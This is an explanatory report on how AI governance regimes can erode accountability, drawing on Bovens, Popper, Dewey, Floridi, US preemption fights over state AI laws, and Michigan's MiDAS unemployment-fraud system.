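# How AI governance regimes can erode accountability over time

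## What is accountability, and how does a democracy correct its mistakes?

An AI governance regime is the set of laws, standards, agencies, company policies and routines through which a society tries to control how people build and use artificial intelligence. The European Union's AI Act is part of such a regime, as are the voluntary safety commitments of leading AI companies. People usually set up these arrangements to make powerful organisations answer for what they do, but over the years some may make it harder for the public to find and undo mistakes. Assessing that risk requires a fairly exact definition of accountability, because politicians and scholars use the word for almost anything good about government.

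### Accountability as a relation

Writers on AI often borrow their definition of accountability from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he wanted a definition narrow enough that a researcher could check whether a given official is subject to accountability at all. It involves an actor, such as an official or an agency, and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or even a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

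Suppose a welfare office refuses a woman housing benefit because a clerk has counted her lodger's wages as her own. At first she knows only that she was refused. When she appeals to a tribunal, the office must provide information by handing over its file, including the income figure it used and the rule it applied. The hearing then allows debate, since the tribunal can ask where the figure came from and she can produce the lodger's payslips. If the tribunal finds against the office, it can impose consequences by setting aside the refusal and ordering back payment.

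An arrangement that lacks any one of these is something other than accountability. An office that publishes its rules and refusal rates on a website is transparent, but Bovens counts transparency only as a prerequisite, since no particular forum has to look at the figures or ask about them. An office that consults claimants before it writes its rules offers them participation. That may be valuable, but accountability in Bovens's sense comes after the office has acted.

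Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens thinks consequences must at least be possible, because otherwise an official who volunteers some information would count as held to account. But he accepts mild consequences, such as bad publicity, and indirect ones. For example, an ombudsman who cannot order anything may still write a critical report, which parliament may raise with the minister, who may then put pressure on the office. His definition therefore includes some weak arrangements, and whether an arrangement is any good is a separate question.

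### Voters, courts and reporters

The welfare office answers to several forums at once, and they care about different things.

Voters are at the end of a long chain of accountability. The clerk answers to the head of the office, who answers to a minister, who answers to parliament, whose members face an election. Each level delegates power to the one below, which must then account for how it used that power. The chain is nearly useless to the woman with the lodger, since no election will be decided by one housing claim. Voters can at best judge a pattern of wrong refusals, and only if somebody has shown it to them.

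Courts can deal with individual cases. They apply detailed legal standards, which is why Bovens considers legal accountability the least ambiguous kind. Auditors, inspectors and ombudsmen examine how a whole agency runs. Most have little power to enforce their recommendations and rely on the authority of the minister or parliament they report to.

The press, charities and client associations usually have the weakest formal position, because an agency seldom owes them an answer. Bovens leaves open whether citizens' panels and interest groups are full accountability forums, since many can neither judge nor sanction. But a charity that has seen forty similar refusals can see a pattern that no single claimant would notice. A newspaper can bring the story to voters, who can punish a minister, and to auditors, who can inspect the agency's files.

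### The four links of self-correction

Bovens finds three reasons in the literature for wanting accountability: it gives citizens control over government, restrains abuse of power, and makes officials learn. These aims can conflict. Very strict controls against corruption, for example, may make an agency so focused on procedure that its staff stop thinking about whether their policies work. The third reason matters most for this report because it concerns self-correction, a political system's capacity to detect its own mistakes, identify who is responsible, and reverse them.

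A democracy corrects a mistake in four steps. Someone detects the failure, someone traces it to the person, office or rule that produced it, someone brings it before a body with authority over that source, and that body reverses it. In the housing case, the woman's appeal may go through all four steps and win her the money without correcting the underlying failure. If every clerk in the office counts lodgers' wages as the tenant's, the office will keep refusing claimants like her until it changes that practice.

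It is often hard to trace a policy to the people responsible for it, because it crosses many desks and committees, and the people who shaped it have often left before anyone can see that it works badly. Bovens describes the result as an interplay of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". A forum can get round this by holding the whole organisation liable, or the person at the top, or every member of a small body such as a cabinet. It can also judge each official on their own contribution, which is the fairest course but requires the most knowledge of who did what. AI adds more contributors. Theodore Lechterman (2021) points out in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* that an AI system typically combines the work of countless parties, and that its operators have also handed part of the decision to a machine.

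### Correction as the case for democracy

One classic defence of democracy is that it lets people remove bad rulers peacefully. The philosopher Karl Popper thought that political theory since Plato had been stuck on the wrong question, who should rule. In *From the archives*, an article for *The Economist*, Popper (1988) asked instead how a state can be set up so that people can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. In a democracy, a majority can vote the government out. Popper did not claim that majorities are usually right. He thought it mattered more that they could dismiss a bad government they had elected.

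Voters must therefore be able to tell whom to dismiss. Popper opposed proportional representation largely because it tends to produce coalitions in which each party can say the others forced its decisions, so voters hold nobody responsible on election day. Popper preferred a two-party system, while admitting that it would hold down other parties. One can doubt that remedy and still accept that voters need to know who is responsible. But the argument doesn't account for civil servants, who, as Popper mentions only in passing, are hard, perhaps impossible, to hold to account. Voters cannot remove a clerk in the welfare office, and officials like that clerk make most of the decisions that affect people's lives.

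The American philosopher John Dewey saw democracy primarily as a way of collecting information. Elizabeth Anderson, in *The Epistemology of Democracy* (2006), compares this view with two mathematical alternatives. The Condorcet jury theorem shows that if voters judge independently, and each is more likely right than wrong, a large majority is almost certain to be right. The "diversity trumps ability" theorem gives conditions under which a varied group of problem solvers outperforms a group of the best individual problem solvers. Anderson prefers Dewey's model, which treats policies as experiments whose results the public reports, because it better explains three features of democracies: participants know different things, they discuss as well as vote, and they respond to decisions through elections and protests.

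Dewey illustrated this with a shoe, whose wearer knows best where it pinches even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. He also concluded that the more experts become a class apart, the less they know of the needs they are supposed to serve. Anderson's example is community forestry in South Asia, where local groups suppressed women's participation and so damaged their own ability to learn. Evidently, a group can formally govern itself and still fail to hear from members who know where it has gone wrong.

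This argument concerns a democracy's capacity to correct its mistakes. It does not prove that any given democracy does so quickly, and it depends on people being able to recognise a mistake. In the housing case they can, because the law specifies whose income counts. With new technology, the standard may be in dispute. Lechterman argues that accountability mainly verifies compliance with settled norms and cannot establish which norms people should adopt. A forum may then obtain a full account of what a company did and still be unable to judge whether it was wrong. Lechterman still sees some use in accountability in such cases, since it can expose and discourage conduct that almost everyone would condemn.

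### Police patrols and fire alarms

Detection is the first step in the loop, and a legislature can do it in two ways. The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz called these police patrols and fire alarms in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984). In police patrols, legislators look for problems whether or not anyone has complained. They read agency documents, commission studies, observe work in the field and hold hearings. With fire alarms, they pass laws that give citizens and interest groups access to information, the right to challenge an agency in court and help in organising, and then rely on them to report problems.

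*Introduction to the American Political Process*, Asya Magazinnik's lecture course at MIT, bases the argument on the assumptions that members of Congress want to be re-elected and that agencies act as their agents. Patrols are expensive, and much of what they find matters to no voter. An alarm brings legislators a grievance that a constituent already has, and an interest group pays for the monitoring, so legislators prefer alarms. A Congress that hardly ever patrols may still have the bureaucracy well under control.

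That conclusion is probably too optimistic. Rachel Potter, one of the critics Magazinnik discusses, objects that agencies often move first and use the procedures Congress designs for them to their own advantage. The Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, ran to more than 2,400 pages but left open whether insured women would pay for contraception, and the health department settled that question by writing a rule.

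An alarm also works only for harms that somebody notices, connects with the agency and has the means to complain about. If the refusal letter gives no figures, the woman with the lodger doesn't know there is an error to report. Dan Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for arrangements that stop affected people from influencing the system that made the decision. A patrol would catch her kind of case, because an inspector who checked a hundred refused claims at random would find the lodgers' wages in the calculations even if nobody had complained. Patrols and alarms can partly replace each other, so a government that has given up patrolling has more reason to keep its alarms working.

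### What a weaker link costs

To illustrate how much it matters if each link in the loop gets a little worse, suppose that each of the four links works with probability *p* in any year, independently of the others, and that a correction needs all four to work in the same year. The chance of correction in a year is then *p*⁴, and a failure lasts 1/*p*⁴ years on average. The values of *p* below are invented.

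| Probability that each link works in a year | Chance of correction in a year | Average duration of a failure | Failures still uncorrected after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for all four | 0.66 | 1.5 years | under 1% |
| 0.7 for all four | 0.24 | 4.2 years | 25% |
| 0.9 for three, 0.3 for the fourth | 0.22 | 4.6 years | 29% |

When each link drops from 0.9 to 0.7, failures last nearly three times as long. Yet an inquiry into the complaints office alone, or the courts alone, might well find only a slight decline. The bottom row shows the same problem arising when three links are healthy and one has mostly stopped working.

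These results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. It holds the probabilities fixed from year to year, treats all failures as alike and restarts the whole process each year. If progress carries over instead, so that a traced failure stays traced and people retry only the broken step the next year, the averages fall to 1.4 and 2.7 years. The difference is smaller but still marked, which suggests that good records are worth having. The model also assumes that the links are independent, which is doubtful because an agency that hides its data blocks both detection and tracing. If all four links always succeeded or failed together, each with a probability of 0.7, the yearly chance of correction would also be 0.7. Some real failures are easy to spot, and others nobody will ever find, however good the averages look. The calculation supports the claim that small losses along a chain can compound,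 but it gives no estimate for any actual government.

### Governing AI and governing with AI

"AI governance" covers two activities, and different parties have to explain themselves in each. The first is governing AI, which means making and enforcing rules for those who build, sell or use AI systems. The actor is typically a company and the forum a regulator, though the regulator must in turn answer to parliament and the courts. The second is governing with AI, where public bodies use AI systems in decisions about benefits, policing or prison sentences. In this case the actor is the public body, and the person who needs an answer is the one the decision is about.

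Tony Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applied Bovens's three conditions to examples of both. The example of governing with AI is COMPAS, a commercial statistical model that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In *State v. Loomis*, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin let judges keep consulting it if they received written warnings about its limits and did not let it determine the sentence. The court could not check the method, which the developer protects as a trade secret. Rost rates accountability here as "strained" because information about the method is withheld and neither the developer nor the jurisdiction has to justify errors before any structured forum. There are some consequences, since several jurisdictions have restricted or dropped such tools.

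The American regime for medical devices that contain AI, an example of governing AI, gets the top rating, "strong". Manufacturers must submit their devices for review before selling them, and the Food and Drug Administration publishes summaries of its decisions and keeps a database of adverse events. Advisory committees provide a forum for debate, and the agency can order recalls or withdraw a device. These are one analyst's ratings, and another analyst might rate differently. Still, the contrast is evidence against the idea that software inherently defeats accountability. COMPAS is simple enough for an outsider to audit, but no institution requires anyone to give outsiders access.

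### Erosion and absence

Rost also reports that no systematic mechanism exists for reporting or investigating errors in algorithmic sentencing. This is evidence of a missing mechanism rather than of erosion, because erosion is a decline from an earlier state and nothing in Rost's account shows that such a mechanism ever existed. The ratings describe a single moment, so they could not show a decline either.

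The distinction between absence and erosion fits one that Bovens draws between two questions: whether a relation counts as accountability at all, which has a yes-or-no answer, and how well it works, which is a matter of degree. Absence is a "no" to the first question. To find erosion, a researcher has to answer either question at two dates and compare the answers. Lechterman similarly traces accountability gaps to two sources. Either the parties never agreed on who owes an account to whom and by what standard, or they agreed and then systematically failed to live up to the agreement. The first looks more like absence, while the second may be erosion if the parties once lived up to it.

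Studying the COMPAS software alone cannot settle whether accountability has eroded, because the answer depends on what the researcher compares. There may never have been accountability for COMPAS itself, but there was for sentences, since judges gave reasons and defendants could appeal. If part of the reasoning is now a trade secret, defendants may have less to argue with than before, which would be erosion. However, accountability may not have eroded, because a judge's private hunches were never open to inspection either.

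Baselines for measuring erosion can easily mislead, even for institutions that scholars have watched for decades. LegBranch's *Does Congress Need a Congressional Oversight Office?* summarises a study by the policy scholar Elaine Kamarck, who holds that Congress has grown less willing to do "police-patrol" oversight (routine monitoring) but still does "fire-alarm" oversight (responding to complaints). According to Brookings' *When Congress Checks Out*, there has never been a golden era of congressional oversight, and in foreign policy it has mostly consisted of responses to scandals and crises. Both claims can be true, because oversight can decline from a level that was never high. But anyone who compares today's Congress with an imagined golden age will overestimate the erosion.

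Good evidence of erosion would therefore track the same relation over time. Sometimes a condition disappears outright, as when a new rule releases the welfare office from its duty to show the tribunal its calculation. Perhaps more often, the conditions formally remain but correction slows, so that the time from the first complaint to a changed practice grows from one year to four. Counts of complaints cannot show erosion by themselves, because a fall in appeals may mean that the office makes fewer mistakes or that claimants have given up. To tell these apart, someone has to measure the mistakes independently, for instance by reassessing a random sample of refused claims every year. If the share of wrong refusals holds steady while appeals and reversals fall, the feedback channel has weakened. Attributing this to an AI system, or to the rules for one, also requires a comparison with similar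 offices that adopted neither, since budgets, backlogs and changes of government can weaken a tribunal too.

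## How do confusing rules weaken accountability?

The welfare claimant in the housing case knew which office had refused her, but when software plays a part in a refusal, even that may be unclear. Suppose a nurse in Denver applies for an apartment, and the landlord's tenant-screening program gives her a low score because it treats her uneven pay from night shifts as a sign that she will miss the rent. Her data is accurate. The landlord bought the program from a vendor, which built it on a large AI company's language model. To get the decision reversed, she has to find out which of these businesses is responsible, what the law required of it, and whether any agency has time for her case. Confusing rules can stop her at any of these steps.

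### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson used the phrase "problem of many hands" for cases in which so many people contribute to a decision that it is hard to blame any of them for the result. Suppose a landlord refuses a tenant because of a score from a screening program. The AI company sold the general-purpose model behind the program without considering tenants, the vendor tuned the program to predict late payment because its customers asked for that, and the landlord only followed the score. Each can truthfully say that the refusal depended on somebody else.

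This can happen even when no law is confusing, and a clear law can fix it. A legislature could make the landlord liable for every wrongful refusal, whatever the cause, and leave him to recover his losses from the vendor. The nurse would then not need to know anything about the software. The problem arises when lawmakers give each business a separate duty, such as testing for the AI company, documentation for the vendor and a written notice for the landlord. Even if all three comply, the nurse may still be without an apartment and have no one to hold responsible.

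Rules can also increase the number of people who share control of an AI system within a single company. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) gives the example of a lender that uses AI. Engineers run the infrastructure, a compliance unit interprets the regulations, lawyers manage liability, a data team looks after the datasets and operational managers apply the results. When a new regulation arrives, such a company tends to add another layer of oversight without rethinking who can order a change. The paper predicts that regulatory pressure adds formal governance structures while making authority over the AI system less concentrated, but it does not test this theory. Whether the prediction holds must also depend on the kind of rule. British financial regulation, for example, requires banks to assign key responsibilities to named senior managers, which reduces the number of people who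 share control.

### Do voters punish a government they cannot pin down?

Political scientists have studied a similar problem in elections, where they can measure it. Many studies of individual countries had found that growth, inflation and unemployment affect a government's popularity, but comparisons between countries had found only weak and inconsistent effects. Powell and Whitten (1993), in *A Cross-National Analysis of Economic Voting*, suspected that the comparisons had left out politics. Voters may punish a government for a bad economy only if they can tell that the government was in charge of it.

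Powell and Whitten analysed 102 elections in 19 industrialised democracies, taking account of each government's ideological image, its electoral base and the clarity of its responsibility. In their view, coalitions blur responsibility, as do minority governments, undisciplined parties, and opponents who control the upper house or chair important committees. They found that voters held governing parties responsible for the economy only where responsibility was clear. This fits Popper's complaint that coalition partners can always blame each other.

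Later researchers have struggled to settle the matter, partly because they measure clarity differently. Royed, Borrelli and Leyden (2000), in *Is Clarity of Responsibility Important for Economic Voting?*, retested the hypothesis with alternative indicators and more recent elections. In a follow-up also called *A cross-national analysis of economic voting*, researchers at the universities of Montreal and Rochester built an index of clarity that can change over time within a country and applied it to eight European countries over 16 years. *Economic Voting in Latin America* (2018), which covers presidential elections in 18 countries, found that institutions strongly affected economic voting there too, but that the European idea of clarity fitted the region poorly.

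*Clarifying Clarity of Responsibility* reports the result that is hardest to reconcile with the hypothesis. Most earlier work had split elections into high-clarity and low-clarity groups and analysed each group separately, whereas this study analysed a large number of elections together. It found some signs of a difference, but neither institutional rules nor the distribution of power significantly changed the effect of economic growth on the vote.

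The mechanism is therefore plausible, but it is not a universal rule. The economy is also unusually easy for voters to judge, because growth figures come out every quarter and almost everyone expects governments to act on them. But few people know how many tenants a screening program has wrongly turned away. If voters sometimes fail to assign blame for a recession, they will probably do worse with AI, though that is an inference from a different subject.

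### When nobody can tell what the law requires

Even a nurse who has found the right company needs a standard to hold it to. If a law requires "reasonable care" from the vendor and no regulator or court has defined it, the vendor can defend almost any precaution as reasonable. Judges are also reluctant to punish a company for breaking a rule it could not have understood. Vagueness is sometimes worth accepting, because courts can clarify a broad standard case by case, and a fully predictable rule makes it easier for companies to follow its wording without serving its purpose. But until courts decide the first cases, the uncertainty hurts the people with complaints.

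Contradictory rules give a company a different excuse. At a Washington panel in December 2026, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, complained about online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they may collect or keep to do so. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, also reports his worry that states will define AI products differently. A company facing conflicting duties can defend its breach of one by pointing to the other, and that defense may be valid. Moving deadlines have a similar effect. Colorado postponed its AI law before replacing it, and the European Union has postponed parts of its AI Act, so a person harmed in the meantime may find that a duty discussed for years does not yet apply.

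### Rules that outrun their enforcers

Even clear and consistent rules need someone to enforce them. *Policy Accumulation and the Democratic Responsiveness Trap* (Adam, Hurka, Knill and Steinebach, 2019) measures the stock of environmental and social policy in rich democracies. It counts each pairing of a problem the government addresses, such as sulphur emissions from power stations, with an instrument it uses, such as a limit or a tax. Over roughly three decades, the stock grew in the countries it covers because governments responded to new demands by adding measures and seldom abolished old ones.

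Each added policy may be a democratic response to voters who want, for example, cleaner rivers or better pensions. But together these policies can overload the agencies that have to apply them, which then build up backlogs or enforce selectively. Evaluators find it harder to tell which measure had which effect. Policy also becomes so complicated that public debate drifts towards personalities and party tactics.

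In a hypothetical case, an agency's rules grow by 4 per cent a year and its staff by 1 per cent. After twenty years it has a little over twice as many rules and about a fifth more staff, so the staff time available for each rule has fallen by 44 per cent, even though the government never cut the agency's budget. Someone inside the agency then has to decide which rules to neglect, and people like the nurse are unlikely to hear of that decision, though it matters a great deal to them.

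American states are adding rules about AI. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which Schruers heads, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. These totals are little help in judging enforcement, because each state enforces only its own laws and the totals don't include enforcement staff. Adam and colleagues' argument would apply to an attorney general's office if its duties grew faster than its staff. Even then, the remedy might be more staff rather than fewer rules, since a country may have many environmental rules because its citizens want clean air.

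### Floridi and the boy who cried wolf

International bodies have mostly issued non-binding declarations about AI. The philosopher Luciano Floridi argues in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect* that having so many of them does harm. Twenty-eight governments signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023. Summits in Seoul and Paris followed, and in 2026 eighty-eight countries and international organisations adopted the New Delhi Declaration. None of these was binding, though each came with talk of urgency or historic cooperation.

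Floridi calls this "normative inflation", by analogy with a central bank that prints money while the economy produces no more goods. As declarations multiply without more enforcement, each one has less influence on what people do. This leads to a "crying wolf" effect. Unlike in Aesop's fable, the danger is real each time, but people stop responding to the warnings because they have learned that nobody will act on them.

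Floridi argues that three processes erode credibility. People stop paying attention when every summit is called decisive. Their distrust of empty AI declarations spreads to other governance institutions. And companies discover that signing requires nothing of them, so they adopt the language of responsible AI and change very little. People who don't follow the subject may wrongly assume that so much activity must be protecting them, which weakens the pressure for binding law.

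Floridi does not condemn non-binding rules that lead to binding law, as decades of European guidelines on data protection did. He calls these rules "iterative" and contrasts them with "substitutive" rules, which take the place of binding law. He lists four signs that a rule is iterative: a sunset clause or review mechanism, a timetable for a binding instrument, responsibilities assigned to identifiable actors, and some monitoring or reporting. By this test, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi texts are mostly substitutive. The OECD's AI principles are arguably iterative, because countries review one another's progress under them and EU legislators drew on them.

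There is good evidence that AI declarations are weak, but much less that they are getting weaker. Floridi cites a count of 84 documents containing AI ethics principles by 2019, psychological research in which people respond less to repeated warnings when nothing happens afterwards, and a contested finding that countries sometimes treat their citizens worse after ratifying human rights treaties. His longest example is the technology industry's attempt to regulate itself between 2004 and 2019 through codes, advisory councils and ethics boards. Floridi advised or sat on several of these bodies and now says that none of them really changed corporate behaviour at the top. This evidence makes the argument credible, but none of it compares how seriously governments or companies took AI declarations in 2023 with how seriously they took them in 2026.

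Floridi says that the argument would fail if successive declarations made binding agreements more likely. The industry example can support that possibility. In the EU, self-regulation gave way to data protection law, platform laws and the AI Act, so the visible failure of voluntary codes may have helped create demand for legislation. Floridi replies that Europe had a dominant regulator, a specific triggering event and a well-defined subject, and that international AI governance has none of these. This is a fair answer about the chances of a treaty, but it uses those missing conditions to explain much of what the theory had attributed to inflation.

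Another of Floridi's examples, Australia's unlawful Robodebt scheme, does not fit well. The scheme raised automated debts against welfare recipients, and the paper lists it among harms that occurred in places with official AI ethics principles. But Australia published its principles in November 2019, the same month the government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone, so the principles can hardly have made anyone complacent in the years before.

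Floridi holds the institutions and the states behind them jointly responsible, with a duty to coordinate their restraint. That may be right ethically, but it leaves accountability with the problem of many hands, because no forum can call all of them to account.

### The American dispute over state AI laws

The United States has had the reverse of Floridi's problem, with many binding state laws and a federal government trying to displace them. Lawyers call it preemption when federal law overrides state law. The case of the nurse in Denver is a useful test of each step, because Colorado passed one of the broadest of these state laws in 2024. It placed duties on the developers and users of AI systems that help decide who gets housing, jobs or loans. A landlord who relied on such a system would have had to explain a refusal and offer an appeal, with human review where feasible. Only the state's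 attorney general could enforce the law.

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. If the moratorium had survived, Colorado's law might never have helped anyone. At the time, older federal statutes entitled the nurse to learn which screening company had reported on her and to sue if the program discriminated against a protected group. She could also expect protection from the Colorado Act once it took effect.

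President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. States whose AI rules the administration considered "onerous" would also lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), pointed out that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The order therefore left the landlord's future legal duties unchanged, but the official who would have to enforce them now worked for a state that might lose federal money and face a federal lawsuit over them.

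Colorado gave way before any court had ruled on its Act. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over it, and on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on notices. EPIC says the new version removes many important safety and testing requirements. A notice may still help the nurse, since she can't complain about software she has never heard of. But the new law gives her weaker grounds for complaint against the vendor, because it is hard to call failing to test a product a breach when the law no longer requires the test.

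Strictly speaking, she lost only accountability that she had been promised. Colorado had postponed the 2024 Act until 30 June 2026, so neither the landlord nor the vendor ever owed her the duties in it. If she wanted to punish someone for the loss at the next election, she could blame the governor who signed the replacement, the administration that sued, or Congress, which had passed no law of its own, and each could blame the others.

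Congress's most serious attempt to override state AI laws was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft of 4 June 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts. For three years, it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though states could still regulate how people use the models. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office said the draft would displace a California law on disclosing training data and "federalize" safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. The office added that state attorneys general could still enforce the federal standards.

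Under this draft the nurse could pursue her landlord, who uses the software. Whether Colorado could address a flaw built into the program would depend on where development ends, which is hard to say when a vendor adapts another company's model. The new federal duties would hardly help her, since they concerned severe risks, such as an incident that kills or injures more than 50 people. On 16 June, 203 state legislators asked Congress to drop the preemption. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that they included 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, so party loyalty does not explain the objection.

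By a vote of 2 to 0 on 1 July, the Federal Trade Commission invited the public to comment on a draft policy statement. Under the draft, federal regulatory schemes would override conflicting state laws like Colorado's, even if Congress never said so. EPIC responded that the commission has no power to preempt state law. A proposed statement does not bind courts, and Colorado had already replaced its 2024 Act. But a lawyer advising the nurse in July would still have had to explain that Colorado's new law would not take effect until January 2027, that a federal agency thought federal rules might override parts of such laws, and that no judge had decided whether they did.

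Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the largest would have to hire licensed outside bodies to assess their safety work. States could not impose new substantive duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting, but they would keep their general laws, rules for businesses that use AI, and protections for minors.

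This would change little for the nurse. The bill would do more for someone hurt in a catastrophe, such as a patient in a hospital that an AI system had attacked. It would establish a responsible party, and the federal attorney general, or any state attorney general who opted in, could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The summary mentions no right for victims to sue under the Act, though they could still sue under ordinary state law. If every attorney general declined to act, the federal standards would do little for the patient.

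On 19 November, after Democrats had won both chambers of Congress, Trahan published a revised outline with "floor preemption", which would override only state laws less protective than the federal one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November. A floor would leave victims more state officials to turn to, but someone would have to decide which state laws meet it. For example, a state law might require incident reports within a day but cover fewer companies than the federal law, and it would be unclear which was more protective. A court would presumably have to rule, and until it did, companies and victims would be as unsure as before.

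### Fifty experiments or one rule

Defenders of state laws think some of this untidiness is useful. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, told the December panel that states are "laboratories of democracy" whose different approaches give Congress examples to build on. This is close to Dewey's view of policies as experiments. If one state requires AI companies to test for discrimination and its neighbour requires only a notice, researchers can eventually compare how tenants fare in each.

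But an experiment has to run before anyone can learn from it. Colorado replaced its Act before the first landlord had to comply, so the country learned almost nothing about the law's effects, though it did learn a good deal about the politics of passing one. Fiefia's own bill, which would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents, also never took effect. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a Utah House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to oppose it.

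Schruers replies that companies need a harmonised national approach, and that small businesses may leave states where compliance is too hard. His group also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. That estimate rests on the group's own assumptions and has no bearing on accountability. The argument about compliance is better, but it describes confusion for companies that operate nationally. The nurse lives in Colorado, so she needs to understand that state's law and whatever federal law applies. The other 49 states' rules confuse her only if the company can use them to avoid accountability.

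A single federal rule would make some things clearer for voters, because Congress would plainly be responsible for it. But voters could no longer turn to their state for a stronger rule. Brad Carson, whose group Americans for Responsible Innovation campaigned against the June draft, argued that it turned the floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling, and that state lawmakers had served as a backstop while Congress stalled. If a federal standard is too weak and states can't set stronger ones, they have to wait for Congress to notice. The sunset clause in the June draft would have forced Congress to revisit the standard after three years, though Fiefia calls three years "a lifetime in AI".

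Much of this conflict comes from treating the power to write a rule and the power to enforce it as inseparable. The FRONTIER Act partly separates them by letting state attorneys general enforce a standard written by Congress. Companies would know what to do, and victims could turn to several officials. But states could not fix a bad standard. For that reason, the legal scholar Charlie Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judges the June draft worse than nothing as written, even though he calls it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety. Butler instead proposes that Congress match the strongest protections states have already adopted and let courts resolve any remaining direct conflicts. Companies would then have a demanding common standard, and states could still act if it proved inadequate.

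## How do warnings from affected people and insiders stop getting through?

A person who knows which office or company is responsible for a decision still has to get a complaint to someone who can change it. Appeals, complaint lines, incident reports and insider disclosures are all feedback channels that can stop working while they still exist on paper.

### How an accountability sink works

Dan Davies, a British writer and former bank analyst, described the accountability sink in his book *The Unaccountability Machine*. Working Library's *Accountability sinks* illustrates the idea with a hotel. A senior manager cuts the cleaning staff to improve the accounts, and a guest then finds her room isn't ready. The clerk is the only person she can complain to. He can offer her a voucher, but he can't hire a cleaner and has no way to tell the manager what the cuts have done. The manager sees that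 costs have fallen and has no reason to reconsider.

Davies also proposes a "fundamental law" that people can be accountable for a decision only to the extent that they can change it. By that rule, the clerk can apologise for the missing room but is not accountable for it.

A sink can form without anyone intending it. In 1999, staff of the Dutch airline KLM destroyed a shipment of squirrels that had arrived without the right papers, a case described in the book and in New Statesman's *The end of accountability* (2024). The staff were following an instruction from officials who did not have to look at the squirrels.

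Some sinks are useful. In an interview for Salon's *Why the world stopped making sense* (2025), Davies accepts that people want a judge to follow written rules so that they don't depend on one person's prejudices. Such a judge passes part of the decision to a policy, much as the hotel clerk does. The difference is presumably that the losing party can appeal and voters can press for a new statute, so the complaint can be taken elsewhere.

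The political scientist Margaret Levi thinks this account neglects politics and power. Her example, in the Niskanen Center's *When politics dams feedback*, is the Colorado River, whose water several American states divided by a compact in 1922. Over the following decades, the authorities built dams and allocated water in ways that drained the basin, ignoring scientists and the people who were losing out. Levi argues that they did so because powerful farmers and cities wanted the water, so better communication would have changed little. She adds that officials receive conflicting complaints and need some way to choose between them, which a clearer channel for complaints doesn't provide.

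Davies and Levi would expect different responses to news of a failure. If the main problem is an accountability sink, officials should change course fairly soon after they learn what is going wrong. If the main problem is power, they will carry on even though they know. Most real cases involve both, but asking who knew what, and when, helps to separate them.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Grant Bauserman collected unemployment benefits in Michigan from September 2013 to March 2014. In December 2014, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency told him that he had been ineligible, had misled it, and owed $19,910. He protested on time through the agency's website. The agency forwarded his protest to the state's hearing office, which sent it back. In June 2015, the agency seized his tax refund anyway. It did not accept that he had been eligible and honest until that September, after reviewing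 what he had submitted, and it later returned the money. The Michigan Supreme Court recounts these events in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022).

The accusation came from MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, which the agency used to decide fraud cases from October 2013 to August 2015. Bauserman knew he had been accused, but Teddy Broe, who sued alongside him, already owed more than $8,000 when he wrote to explain that he hadn't received the agency's messages. The Associated Press (2017) reported that their class action alleged the software sent questions to claimants' online accounts, where many never saw them, and then ruled against people who didn't answer.

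The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from those two years, which involved 49,910 people. The case numbers and percentages below for each type of finding come from the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The estimated reversals and the total are calculated from these figures.

| Fraud findings that nobody appealed | Cases | Share reversed on review | Approximate number reversed |
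|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

Claimants had settled another 4,955 cases through appeals, about 7 per cent of all the findings. So roughly 44,000 findings that the agency itself later reversed had produced no appeal. An official who took a low appeal rate as a sign of accuracy would have concluded that MiDAS was working well. In the year to September 2016, administrative law judges reversed or changed the agency's decision in 41 per cent of cases, so appealing was often worthwhile.

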